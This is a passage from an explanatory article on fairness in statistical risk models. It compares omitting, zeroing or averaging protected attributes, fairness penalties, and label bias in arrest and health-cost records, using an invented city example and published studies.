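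Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one feature as a legitimate predictor. A component is then allowed if it is no longer a proxy once that feature is removed and its association with the protected attribute is not much stronger than the feature's own. Suppose that arrests are exempt in the city, both thresholds are 0.05, and a component's association may exceed that of arrests by at most 0.05. The second version of the city has no forbidden proxy. The first version still has one after the protected attribute is left out, because the mixture with 18% of the arrests term has an association of 0.39, far above the 0.20 for arrests alone.

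In Chicago, no component had an association with race above 0.033 once gang membership was exempted. In the crime-rate model, exempting any single variable made little difference, because others could replace it. Exempting a feature also assumes that the feature is sound. If heavier patrols produced group 1's extra arrests, or if the police recorded gang membership unevenly, the exemption would excuse the part of the model that most needs examination.

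Tschantz doubts that a precise ban on proxies is workable, arguing that it would have to use an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification. For an additive model, measuring how much a feature substitutes for the protected attribute is more informative than deciding whether the feature is a proxy, but the measurement requires data on that attribute.

### Results of omission in practice

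Lamba and colleagues compared models with and without the attribute on four practical problems, three of which came from their work with governments. In each, an organization could help only a limited number of cases, so the model produced a shortlist of those at greatest risk. The fairness measure was recall, the share of cases in real need that reached the shortlist, which they compared between groups. Models built only for accuracy had disparities of 30% to 100%. Leaving out the attribute had mixed effects:

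| Problem | Attribute omitted | Effect on the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Funding appeals by teachers on an American website | Poverty level | Somewhat smaller |
| Pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador | Age relative to grade | Somewhat smaller, with a moderate loss of accuracy |
| Housing inspections in San Jose | Median income | No effect |
| Mental health outreach to former inmates in Kansas | Race | Slightly larger on average |

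The housing data had 1,657 features and the Kansas data 3,465, so the models had many ways to recover the missing information. Most of the models were not additive, and Lamba and colleagues reselected the most accurate one after each change, so part of the effect may come from switching to a different type of model. The average difference in the Kansas data was also slight. But the study shows that leaving out the protected attribute is unreliable even when the data come from real programmes rather than standard research datasets.

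In the city, leaving out the protected attribute lowers group 1's average score from 3 to 2.72 and raises group 0's from 0 to 0.28. This benefits group 1 if a high score leads to detention. But if a high score leads to help and the group's recorded need is real, the omission can hurt group 1, because its members lose places on the shortlist.

In the study, only methods that set a separate cutoff for each group consistently removed the disparities, and they did so without appreciably reducing accuracy. But these methods require the organization to know each person's group when it makes the decision, a requirement that leaving out the protected attribute avoids.

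Ceccon and colleagues also left the protected attribute out of every model's inputs, so their experiments with false labels show when omission fails. In the Adult census data, they changed 20% of the high incomes recorded for women in the training set to low ones. A logistic regression then correctly identified a smaller share of the women with high incomes, and the gap between men and women in that share rose from 0.08 to 0.21. When they changed all of the women's high incomes, the gap reached 0.55. Changing Black defendants' favourable outcomes in COMPAS in the same way made no statistically significant difference to the racial gap.

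The contrast probably arises because the other features are stronger proxies for sex in Adult than for race in COMPAS. A second model predicted sex from the other Adult features with an area under the curve of 0.93, but the figure for race in COMPAS was only 0.69. When a model can't distinguish the groups, false labels for one group reduce its accuracy for both. The smaller gap in COMPAS therefore doesn't show that the model was unaffected by the false labels.

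Developers can also drop the strongest proxy. This greatly reduced unfairness in the Adult data when marital status was the protected attribute, but hardly changed it in newer census data with weak proxies. In the city, dropping neighbourhood raises the arrests coefficient to 2.2 and reduces the gap from 2.45 to 2.2. The remaining excess over 2 is part of the arrests graph, and a developer can't drop arrests without losing most of the model's accuracy.

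### The law in late 2026

American law restricts the use of protected attributes even for well-meant corrections. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to consider an applicant's race or sex and often forbids them to ask about either, though mortgage lenders must collect such data for monitoring. The Civil Rights Act prohibits cutoffs on employment tests that differ by race or sex, so employers can't use the group-specific cutoffs that Lamba and colleagues found worked best.

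Disparate-impact rules used to cover unintended proxies in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed this with a rule issued on April 22, 2026. The rule removed the "effects test" and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's official page for the regulation. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, says the rule took effect on July 21, 2026 and that the agency had never taken this position before. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

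Lenders still have reasons to look for proxies. A legal analysis on Mondaq from the time of the rule advised them to keep checking for proxy discrimination and noted that they could still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. But federal enforcement has weakened more widely. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

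The NCLC, a consumer law organization, describes a case in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn the credit rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed another challenge to the rule on October 29, 2026.

Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Data protection law normally prohibits such processing. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias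 or the retention period has ended.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them, so developers should check the current consolidated text before relying on Article 10(5). Sex and nationality are not special categories, so a developer can test for bias on either under the ordinary data protection rules. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to look for bias and correct it but does not define the method.

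## Removing the protected attribute's term after training

When a developer leaves race out of a model, features such as postcode and earlier arrests take over part of its effect. To avoid this, zeroing trains the model with race included, then deletes race's contribution before anyone uses the scores. During training, the race term accounts for differences in recorded outcomes between people who are alike on every other feature, so the other features' graphs don't have to account for them. The developer needs to know the race of the people in the training data, but a court or lender can use the finished model without knowing the race of the people it scores.

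### From averaging to zeroing

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a version of this for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. They illustrated it with an American system that identifies unemployed people who are likely to need help finding work. Their method first fits a linear model with every feature, including the protected attribute. To calculate a score, it then replaces the person's own value of the attribute with the population average $\bar A$:

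$$\text{score} = b + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_K x_K + \gamma \bar A$$

The last term is now the same for everyone. The model still uses contentious features such as postcodes, but only for what they predict among people of the same group.

In an additive model, the equivalent step is to replace the attribute's contribution to each person's prediction with the average value of its graph. If the graph is centred, that average is zero, so deleting the graph has the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this for neural additive models, also to keep the attribute's effect from spreading to correlated features.

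They also write that a developer can delete a centred graph without biasing the predictions. This is true of the average score, but not of the average probability when the outcome is yes-or-no. Suppose two equally large groups have log-odds of −3 and −1, or probabilities of 4.7% and 26.9%, which average 15.8%. Deleting the graph gives everyone log-odds of −2, a probability of 11.9%, so the model now predicts too few cases overall. Raising the model's constant corrects this.

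The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz include this kind of requirement among possible responses to proxy discrimination. Firms would have to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables.

### Three models of the invented city

In the first version of the invented city, where $y = 2x + A$ plus noise, the centred group graph has heights of −0.5 and +0.5. Deleting it leaves a score of $2x + 0.5$:

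| Model | Score | Group gap | Mean squared error | Error in each group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | $2x + A$ | 3 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Refitted without the group | $0.17 + 2.14x + 0.52z$ | 2.45 | 4.14 | 0.28 |
| Zeroed | $0.5 + 2x$ | 2 | 4.25 | 0.5 |

Setting the group term to zero after training removes its whole contribution to the gap, while refitting the model without the group attribute removes only a little over half of it. After zeroing, the neighbourhood graph stays flat, so two people with the same arrests get the same score wherever they live.

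The zeroed model is less accurate than the refitted one because the refitted model uses neighbourhood and arrests as proxies for each person's group. Zeroing a term with coefficient $\gamma$ raises the mean squared error by $\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$. With a near-perfect proxy for the group, refitting would raise the error by almost nothing but leave nearly all of the group term's contribution in place, while zeroing would remove all of that contribution and still raise the error by 0.25.

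Zeroing also breaks calibration within groups, the property that, in each group, people with a given score have an average recorded outcome equal to that score. Members of group 1 now have outcomes averaging 0.5 above their scores, and members of group 0 have outcomes averaging 0.5 below. Changing the constant can't correct both errors. As with omission, the lower scores for group 1 are a correction if the extra $A$ comes from biased recording and a high score leads to detention, but they can deny people help if their need is real. Zeroing has a larger effect than omission.

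These figures assume that training gave the group its full effect, which not every fitting method does. If the group's coefficient is $c$ instead of 1 and the other terms adjust to it, the gap after zeroing is

$$2 + 0.45\,(1 - c)$$

Among linear models whose error is within 1% of the best, the gap left after zeroing the protected attribute's term ranges from 1.76 to 2.24. In the extreme case, a sparse method gives the group no effect at all, so the term's graph is flat and deleting it leaves the gap at 2.45. Zeroing therefore works best with a method that doesn't shrink or skip that term.

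### The Train Then Mask theorem

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, gave the procedure a formal justification under the name Train Then Mask. They start from $h^*$, the most accurate classifier that uses all the features. It returns a number between 0 and 1 and assigns people above ½ to the positive class. They then define two faults that another classifier $h$ could have:

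- *Explicit discrimination*: two people who differ only in the protected attribute receive different scores from $h$.
- *Latent discrimination*: $h$ changes the ranking within a group. To avoid this fault, $h$ must give equal scores to two members of the same group whenever $h^*$ does, and if $h^*$ scores one of them higher, $h$ must not score that person lower.

The second definition compares people within one group, even though discrimination concerns differences between groups, because Ghili and colleagues treat changes in ranking as a symptom of proxy use. For example, suppose one member of group 1 in the city has arrests of 0.6 and lives in neighbourhood 0, and another has arrests of 0.5 and lives in neighbourhood 1. The full model gives them 2.2 and 2.0. The zeroed model gives them 1.7 and 1.5, which keeps their order. The refitted model gives them 1.46 and 1.76, which reverses their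 order because it uses neighbourhood as a proxy for group membership.

The theorem requires that $h^*$ be *separable*, which means that it can be written as

$$h^*(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_\ell) = g\big(x_0, K(x_1, \dots, x_\ell)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the protected attribute. The function $K$ combines all the other features into one number, and $g$ combines that number with the attribute. If $g$ always increases with $K$, the most accurate classifier that has neither fault makes the same decisions as

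$$h^*(0, x_1, \dots, x_\ell) + \tau$$

for some constant $\tau$. In other words, the developer trains on everything, treats everybody as a member of group 0, and adjusts the cutoff.

The proof starts from the fact that a classifier without explicit discrimination ignores the attribute, so its scores don't change if we treat everyone as a member of group 0. The second definition then requires it to follow the ranking that $h^*$ gives to members of group 0, so everyone it accepts ranks at least as high as everyone it rejects, and a single cutoff reproduces its decisions. The constant $\tau$ moves that cutoff to ½. Conversely, separability means that $K$ ranks people in the same order in both groups, so the masked classifier has neither fault whatever the value of $\tau$. The developer can choose the value that is most accurate on held-out data.

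An additive model without pair terms for the attribute is always separable. $K$ is the constant plus the heights of all the other graphs, and $g$ adds the attribute's height and converts the sum to a probability. Everyone in a group has the same attribute height, so adding it to their scores cannot change their order within the group.

A pair term can break the condition. Suppose a model's score is $2x$, where $x$ is a person's arrests, plus 1 for members of group 1 who live in neighbourhood 1. Compare a person with arrests of 0.6 in neighbourhood 0 and another with arrests of 0.4 in neighbourhood 1. Their scores are 1.2 and 0.8 if both belong to group 0, but 1.2 and 1.8 if both belong to group 1. No score that ignores the group can reproduce both orders. Ghili and colleagues prove that a fair classifier that preserves every strict difference in rank can exist only when $h^*$ is separable.

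The original definition is less demanding because it allows ties. A classifier that gives everyone the same score has neither fault, so passing both tests doesn't show that a model is useful. Passing them also doesn't limit the gap between the groups.

### The premise about rankings, and the remaining gap

Ghili and colleagues infer that if $h^*$ ranks one member of a group above another, the first is "more qualified". But $h^*$ learned its ranking from recorded outcomes, so the inference holds only if those outcomes give the correct ranking within each group.

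Removing the group term can fail even when the groups do not differ. Suppose the police watch neighbourhood 1 more closely and record more trouble there for the same conduct, whichever group the residents belong to. The neighbourhood graph will have a step even when the group is in the model, and zeroing the group term will not remove it. A developer who flattened the neighbourhood graph to correct for the skewed records would change the rankings within each group, which is latent discrimination under the definition.

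A perfect ranking within each group does not show how the groups compare with each other. The gap of 2 that remains after zeroing comes from recorded arrests, which may reflect conduct or patrols. If patrols added exactly one point to the record of everyone in group 1, the ranking within the group would stay the same. The zeroed model therefore passes both tests whether the gap reflects conduct or patrols. To correct for the patrols, the developer would have to subtract 2 from the scores of group 1, which the ban on explicit discrimination forbids.

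Zeroing the group term can remove a correction that the model has learned. In the version of the city where $y = 2x - 2A$ plus noise, the group term may correct for arrests that patrols inflated, and the full model gives both groups the same average score. Refitting without the group term makes the over-policed group's average score about 1.1 higher than the other group's, and zeroing the term makes it 2 higher. Doctors face a similar choice with formulas that contain a race term, where deleting the term and refitting the formula can affect patients differently.

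Ghili and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't aim for equal rates. They imagine a college that discriminates against a group whose members have higher test scores. Two applicants have the same test score and the same number of activities, but the college admits only the one outside the protected group. It still admits three of the four applicants from the protected group and two of the four others. Equalizing admission rates would hurt the protected group further, while zeroing the group term would remove the penalty and increase the group's lead in admission rate. The argument is convincing if the test scores are sound, since the recorded decisions are then biased only through the group term.

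### Models that are not additive

In a model that mixes its features, there is no separate term to delete, but averaging still works. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the full model's prediction for a person with features $x$ in group $a$. The averaged score is

$$\sum_a \mu(x, a)\,P(A = a)$$

The actuarial researchers Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich developed this approach, which they call "discrimination-free insurance pricing". The insurer calculates the premium a customer would pay as a member of each group, then averages these premiums using the same weights for every customer.

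The formula also makes the difference from omission clear. A flexible model trained without the attribute learns

$$\sum_a \mu(x, a)\,P(A = a \mid x)$$

where the weights depend on the person's other features. If the spread $u$ in the city's arrests is normally distributed, a resident of neighbourhood 1 with arrests of 0.5 has an 80% chance of belonging to group 1. This model therefore gives the resident 80% of the group effect and a score of 1.8. The same arrests in neighbourhood 0 give a score of 1.2. With fixed weights of one half, both residents get 1.5.

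The choice of weights matters more when the groups have different curves. In the earlier example, each point of arrests adds 2 to the outcome in group 0 and 3 in group 1, so averaging the curves equally gives a score of $2.5x$. The average score is then 1.25, although the average outcome is 1.5. An insurer that set its prices this way would collect too little to cover its claims and would have to raise premiums.

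### Results on real and simulated data

Ghili and colleagues compared the three approaches on census incomes, German credit records and COMPAS, with sex, age and race as the respective protected attributes. They used linear support vector machines, which are separable. The gap here is the difference between the shares of the two groups that the classifier assigned to the positive class:

| Data | Accuracy: full / refitted / masked | Gap: full / refitted / masked |
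|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 0.825 / 0.824 / 0.823 | 0.170 / 0.163 / 0.092 |
| German credit | 0.75 / 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.26 / 0.23 / 0.19 |
| COMPAS | 0.768 / 0.765 / 0.766 | 0.35 / 0.22 / 0.20 |

The first and last rows differ as the theory predicts. In the census data, which contain strong proxies for sex, refitting hardly changes the gap, while masking nearly halves it. On COMPAS, masking adds little. The accuracy losses are small, but Ghili and colleagues caution against calling them negligible, since a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone in the census data is already right 75.6% of the time.

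Some of the changes in the gap also come from the cutoff, which the researchers chose for accuracy. In the census data, masking raised the share of women with a predicted high income from 7.8% to 9.6% and lowered the share of men from 24.8% to 18.8%, so most of the narrowing came from the drop among men. On COMPAS, masking put more people of both races in the positive class. The COMPAS accuracy is also higher than the additive models discussed earlier could reach, so the features or the target may have differed.

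In the same test with neural networks, which don't meet the separability condition, masking still reduced the gaps but no longer preserved the full model's rankings within groups. It reversed the order of about 6% of within-group pairs in the census data and 26% in the credit data. Refitting reversed more in both datasets.

Agarwal and colleagues expected that zeroing race in a neural additive model would lower accuracy on COMPAS, but they did not measure the loss. Kim, Choi and Kim (2022), in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, measured it for an extended version that can multiply the outputs of its feature networks to represent interactions, so deleting the race networks also removes race's interactions. The area under the curve fell from 0.832 to 0.817. Disparate impact, usually the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, rose from 0.349 to 0.524 for Black defendants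 compared with defendants overall, and from 0.398 to 0.547 compared with white defendants. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates, so a large disparity remained.

Kim and colleagues trained what they present as a fair model to predict whether Northpointe had rated a defendant low-risk, not whether the defendant was arrested again. As in the audit of COMPAS, the race term in a model of that score probably stands in for questionnaire answers missing from the data, which had only four features here. Deleting the term makes the model a worse imitation of COMPAS and reveals little about bias in the arrest records. The experiment also doesn't include a model refitted without race, so it can't show how much better zeroing the term is than leaving race out of training.

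In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) apply Pope and Sydnor's method to decisions about whom to detain before trial. They find that none of eight common criminal justice tools used race, but all eight used criminal history or past crime in an area. Removing every feature that correlates with race would leave almost nothing to predict with, so they recommend averaging over race instead. They also propose fitting the model to white defendants only and applying it to everyone.

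They illustrate the methods with 100 imaginary defendants, half of them Black and half white. A criminal record is more common among the Black defendants (80% against 30%), and the outcome is failure to appear in court. The average predicted risks are:

| Model | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Refitted without race | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
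| Averaged over race | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Fitted to white defendants only | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

A criminal record adds 54 percentage points to the predicted risk when the model includes race and 71 points when it is refitted without race. The extra 17 points are the part of the race effect that the refitted model attributes to the record. Averaging over race after training keeps the record's effect at 54 points but lowers the share of variance explained to about 47%, compared with 58% for the full model and 49% for the refitted one.

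Fitting only to white defendants gives lower scores than refitting does, whether or not a person has a record. With a fixed cutoff, a court would therefore detain no more people of either race and might detain fewer. But the model underestimates the recorded risk of Black defendants by 27 percentage points on average. Yang and Dobbie suggest this method may avoid biases in the records if policing distorts white people's records less. That could make the slope for criminal history more reliable, but it doesn't correct the histories of the Black defendants the court applies it to. In New Orleans as Sandra Mayson described it, a slope learned from white defendants would wrongly treat three arrests on a Black man's record as a sign of higher risk.

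In data from New York City's pretrial system, Yang and Dobbie found that both methods would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. They argue that the methods should be constitutional because race affects only the estimation of the model, not the treatment of individuals. As of 2020, they knew of no agency that used either method.

### Penalizing the gap itself

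Zeroing the term leaves any gap between groups that comes through the other features. To reduce that gap too, developers can reweight the training cases, as Amsterdam's developers did, or penalize differences between groups.

Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, tried a penalty with an explainable boosting machine on the census data. They left the training loss unchanged and applied the penalty when searching for the best settings, such as the learning rate and the number of rounds. The search minimized

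$$(1 - \text{AUC}) + \lambda\,\big|P(\hat y = 1 \mid \text{men}) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid \text{women})\big|$$

where AUC is the area under the curve and $\hat y = 1$ is a predicted high income. The AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. The average size of sex's contribution fell from 0.437 to 0.140, which moved sex from fourth to tenth place among the features.

Liyanage and Thayasivam conclude that the penalty reduced the model's reliance on sex, but they don't report the resulting gap between men and women. Marital status and relationship may have taken over its effect. The search could also make the algorithm choose features more greedily, and the greedy EBM in the earlier comparison tended to neglect sex and race even without a fairness goal. The search also drew a new value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 5 for each trial, so it could lower the total by picking a small $\lambda$ instead of finding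 a fairer model.

A penalty in the training loss acts directly on the predictions. In the first version of the city, if the penalty is strong enough to force the gap to zero and the model may use the group, the best linear score is $1.5 + 2x - 2A$. The mean squared error rises to 6.25, and group 1's average score is 1.5 below its recorded average. This correction would be appropriate if biased policing produced the entire recorded difference, but a serious error if it produced none of it.

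If the model may not use the group, the best linear score with no gap is about

$$1.96 + 1.38x - 2.31z$$

and the error rises to 7.48. Neighbourhood is a proxy again, this time in the opposite direction. Of two residents with arrests of 0.5, the one in neighbourhood 0 gets 2.65 and the one in neighbourhood 1 gets 0.35. The groups' averages are equal, but a member of group 1 who lives in neighbourhood 0 now has a much higher score than a member of group 0 with the same arrests who lives in neighbourhood 1.

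## Biased records of the outcome

A developer needs to know how closely the records match what people did before deciding whether to zero a group term, penalize a gap or leave a model alone. The example of the invented city shows why the developer can't learn this by inspecting the model.

### Two worlds, one table

In the second version of the invented city, $x = A + u$ and $y = 2x$ plus noise. In world one, recorded arrests accurately measure earlier offending, and $y$ accurately measures later offending. Group 1 offends more, for whatever reason.

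In world two, the groups offend equally. Earlier offending is $x - A$, which is just $u$, and later offending is

$$y^* = 2(x - A) + \text{noise} = 2x - 2A + \text{noise}$$

Extra policing adds one point to each group 1 member's arrests and two points to their recorded outcome. The recorded outcome is then $y^* + 2A$, which is again $2x$ plus noise.

| | World one | World two |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier offending | $x$ | $x - A$ |
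| True gap in later offending | 2 | 0 |
| Recorded gap | 2 | 2 |
| Model fitted to the records | $2x$ | $2x$ |
| Model fitted to true outcomes | $2x$ | $2x - 2A$ |

The records have the same values of $A$, $x$, $z$ and $y$ in both worlds, so a developer gets the same graphs, heat maps and confidence intervals. The group graph is flat, the gap of 2 comes entirely from arrests, and neither zeroing the group term nor refitting without the group changes anything. But in world two, this model overestimates the offending of everyone in group 1 by two points. If the noise has variance 4, its mean squared error is 4 when measured against the records and 6 when measured against the truth.

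If a developer in world two somehow had the true outcomes, a model trained on them would have a group term of −2, which corrects for the inflated arrests. A reader who thinks a fair model should have a flat group graph would object to this accurate model and accept the one with the error.

It may look like a coincidence that the two distortions match so neatly. But the same patrols that produced someone's earlier arrests are often still there to produce the later ones, and the argument doesn't need an exact match anyway. Suppose that true later offending is always twice true earlier offending, and that policing adds $\delta$ to group 1's arrests and $\epsilon$ to its recorded outcomes. The distance on the group graph is then

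$$\epsilon - 2\delta$$

This single distance depends on two unknown distortions. A distance of 0 is consistent with no distortion, or with distortions of 1 and 2. A distance of 1, as in the first version of the city, is consistent with a small distortion of the outcome alone ($\delta = 0$, $\epsilon = 1$), but also with distortions of 1 and 3, in which case the groups offend equally.

### Which premise could a critic deny?

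Written out, the argument is:

1. What a fitting method produces depends on the training table, the settings and the random seed, but not on how the records came about.
2. At least two histories could have produced the table. In one the recorded gap is real, and in the other the recording process created it.
3. Whether the gap in the model's scores is an error depends on which history is true.
4. A person who inspects only the model and the table has the same evidence in either case.
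5. So that person can't tell whether the gap is an error.

Premise 1 holds for every kind of model, so additive models are no worse off here than neural networks. They are just not exempt.

A pattern in the table can make a history less plausible only to someone who already knows something about how offending is distributed, because one can always construct a version of world one by supposing that every record is correct. A critic might still deny premise 2 for a particular table, since real policing rarely adds the same amount to everyone's record. If patrols catch a larger share of the offences of each person in group 1, the group's arrests will be more spread out as well as higher on average, and an analyst might notice the spread. But a real difference in offending could produce the same spread.

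Premise 3 is false for anyone who wants to predict the records themselves. An insurer that needs to know next year's claims makes no error by predicting claims, even if some patients claim less because they can't get to a doctor. But anyone who uses the same prediction to decide who is sick does make an error.

Premise 4 is the most promising one to challenge, because people who read graphs know things that are not in the table. The medical examples below show that this knowledge is sometimes enough.

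The conclusion also applies to any statistic computed from the table alone, because it has the same value in world one and world two. Ceccon and colleagues combine several such statistics into a Data Bias Profile, which aims to detect label bias and other faults without external information. They present it as a proof of concept, and it may well be a useful warning of risk.

### The assumptions behind a claim of fairness

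Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, made a general version of this point. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as a person's propensity to offend, from the features people can record. They call the first the construct space and the second the observed space. Nobody has access to the construct space, so a guarantee of fairness has to assume something about it. They describe two such assumptions:

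- "What you see is what you get": people who are close together in the records are about equally close in reality.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying qualities.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states both assumptions for outcomes, where $Y'$ is the true outcome and $Y$ is the recorded one. The first assumption is that $Y' = Y$, and the second is that $Y'$ is independent of the group. The first holds in world one and the second in world two.

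Friedler and colleagues prove that a method that gives similar scores to people with similar records is fair if the records are accurate, and that a method that equalizes the groups' decisions is non-discriminatory if the groups are equal. In the city, the best linear score with equal group averages is $1 + 2x - 2A$. In world two, this score is the true model plus a constant. In world one, it scores group 1 one point too low and group 0 one point too high.

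The two assumptions can also both be wrong. If half of the recorded difference is real and policing produced the rest, then equalizing the groups overcorrects. Friedler and colleagues would call the result discriminatory towards the group that actually does better.

They also allow a second reading of "we're all equal": the groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools, and the decision should ignore the difference. Someone can hold this view in world one, and better measurement wouldn't refute it because it is a moral premise.

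### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-documented real case comes from American health care, where many insurers and hospitals use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the inputs, scores and later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

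The scores look fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

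The cause is lower spending on Black patients, whose care costs an average of $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, demands from work and child care, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

This is world two with the sign reversed. Barriers to care reduce both the past costs that the algorithm uses as features and the future costs that it predicts. Because costs at a given score were nearly the same for both races, adding a race term to the score would have produced an almost flat graph. A model that predicted cost from illnesses alone would probably have shown a visible race effect, because of the $1,801 difference in cost. Adding past costs, which predict future costs very well, could therefore flatten the race graph without making the scores a better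 measure of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a second label. In new models trained on the hospital's data, the highest-risk 3% of patients were 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from cost to conditions modestly reduced the share of all costs that these patients accounted for, from 16.5% to 12.1%. Diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor, so the count may miss some illness among Black patients, but blood pressure and blood sugar readings also suggested that the cost label understated their health needs.

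Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but their review raised the share of Black patients enrolled only slightly. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same score.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a statistic called AEquity for choosing between labels before a model is deployed. Among high-risk patients, AEquity differed by 0.47 between Black and white people when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the label was chronic conditions. AEquity compares candidate labels, so it is useful only if someone has collected a better one.

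### Arrests as a label for offending

In world two of the city example, police record more of group 1's offences. The evidence on whether the same is true for Black Americans across every kind of crime is mixed.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, analyzed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the police had recorded both people as Black or white. These are the shares of offences that led to an arrest:

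| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Much of the difference comes from where people live. Simple assaults led to an arrest 26% of the time in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the time in Nashville, where 57% were. Within each city, the two races had similar arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. A model trained on arrests from the whole state would tend to underestimate the risk that people from Memphis will commit another assault.

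Arrest records for drug offences seem to be racially biased. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

To allow for both directions, suppose that policing accounts for a share $\lambda$ of group 1's extra point of arrests, and distorts the outcome to match. The model of true outcomes is then

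$$2x - 2\lambda A$$

World one has $\lambda = 0$ and world two has $\lambda = 1$. If police miss more of group 1's offences, $\lambda$ is negative, and the model fitted to the records scores group 1 too *low*. The new arrests in the COMPAS data include both violent and drug offences, so even the sign of $\lambda$ isn't obvious.

Fogliato and colleagues (2020) examine how such distortions would affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates. They assume that every recorded arrest was deserved, that the records for Black defendants are complete, and that some white defendants reoffended without being caught. If these hidden recidivists make up 12% of white defendants, both races have the same true rate of reoffending, but the differences in error rates grow in most of the scenarios.

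In the records, 23% of white defendants with no new arrest had a higher-risk rating, and 48% of those with a new arrest had a low one. If more than 23% of the hidden recidivists had a higher-risk rating, moving them out of the "no new offence" column lowers the white false positive rate, which was already lower than the rate for black defendants. If more than 48% of them had a low rating, moving them raises the white false negative rate, which was already higher than the rate for black defendants. Both gaps therefore widen if between 23% and 52% of the hidden recidivists had a higher-risk rating. Among all white defendants, 35% had such a rating, which is within that range.

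A test with images had a similar result. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) damaged the labels of one group in a set of photographs and kept the clean labels for comparison. As the share of damaged labels rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in accuracy between groups grew from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the clean labels, but seemed to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the damaged ones.

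### When more features make the predictions worse

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, on the theory that a useless one does no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can fail under label bias. Let $Y'$ be the recorded outcome, $Y$ the true one, $X$ the features already in the model and $Z$ a feature that the developer might add. If the prediction of $Y'$ is linear in $Z$, adding $Z$ makes predictions of $Y$ worse whenever, on average among people with the same $X$,

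$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)$$

have opposite signs. If instead the recorded outcome is just the true one plus independent noise, the usual advice is right and more features help.

The city can show how this happens. Suppose the records are those of the first version, $y = 2x + A$ plus noise, but the groups offend equally, so that policing has added 1 to group 1's arrests and 3 to its recorded outcomes. The mean squared errors of models without the group are:

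| Features | Against the records | Against true offending |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 4.20 | 7.50 |
| Arrests and neighbourhood | 4.14 | 7.81 |

The neighbourhood graph rises by 0.52 from neighbourhood 0 to neighbourhood 1. But among residents with equal arrests, those in neighbourhood 1 have offended less on average, because policing inflated one group's arrests and more of them belong to that group. The graph therefore slopes the wrong way, yet a test on held-out records would still indicate that the feature belongs in the model.

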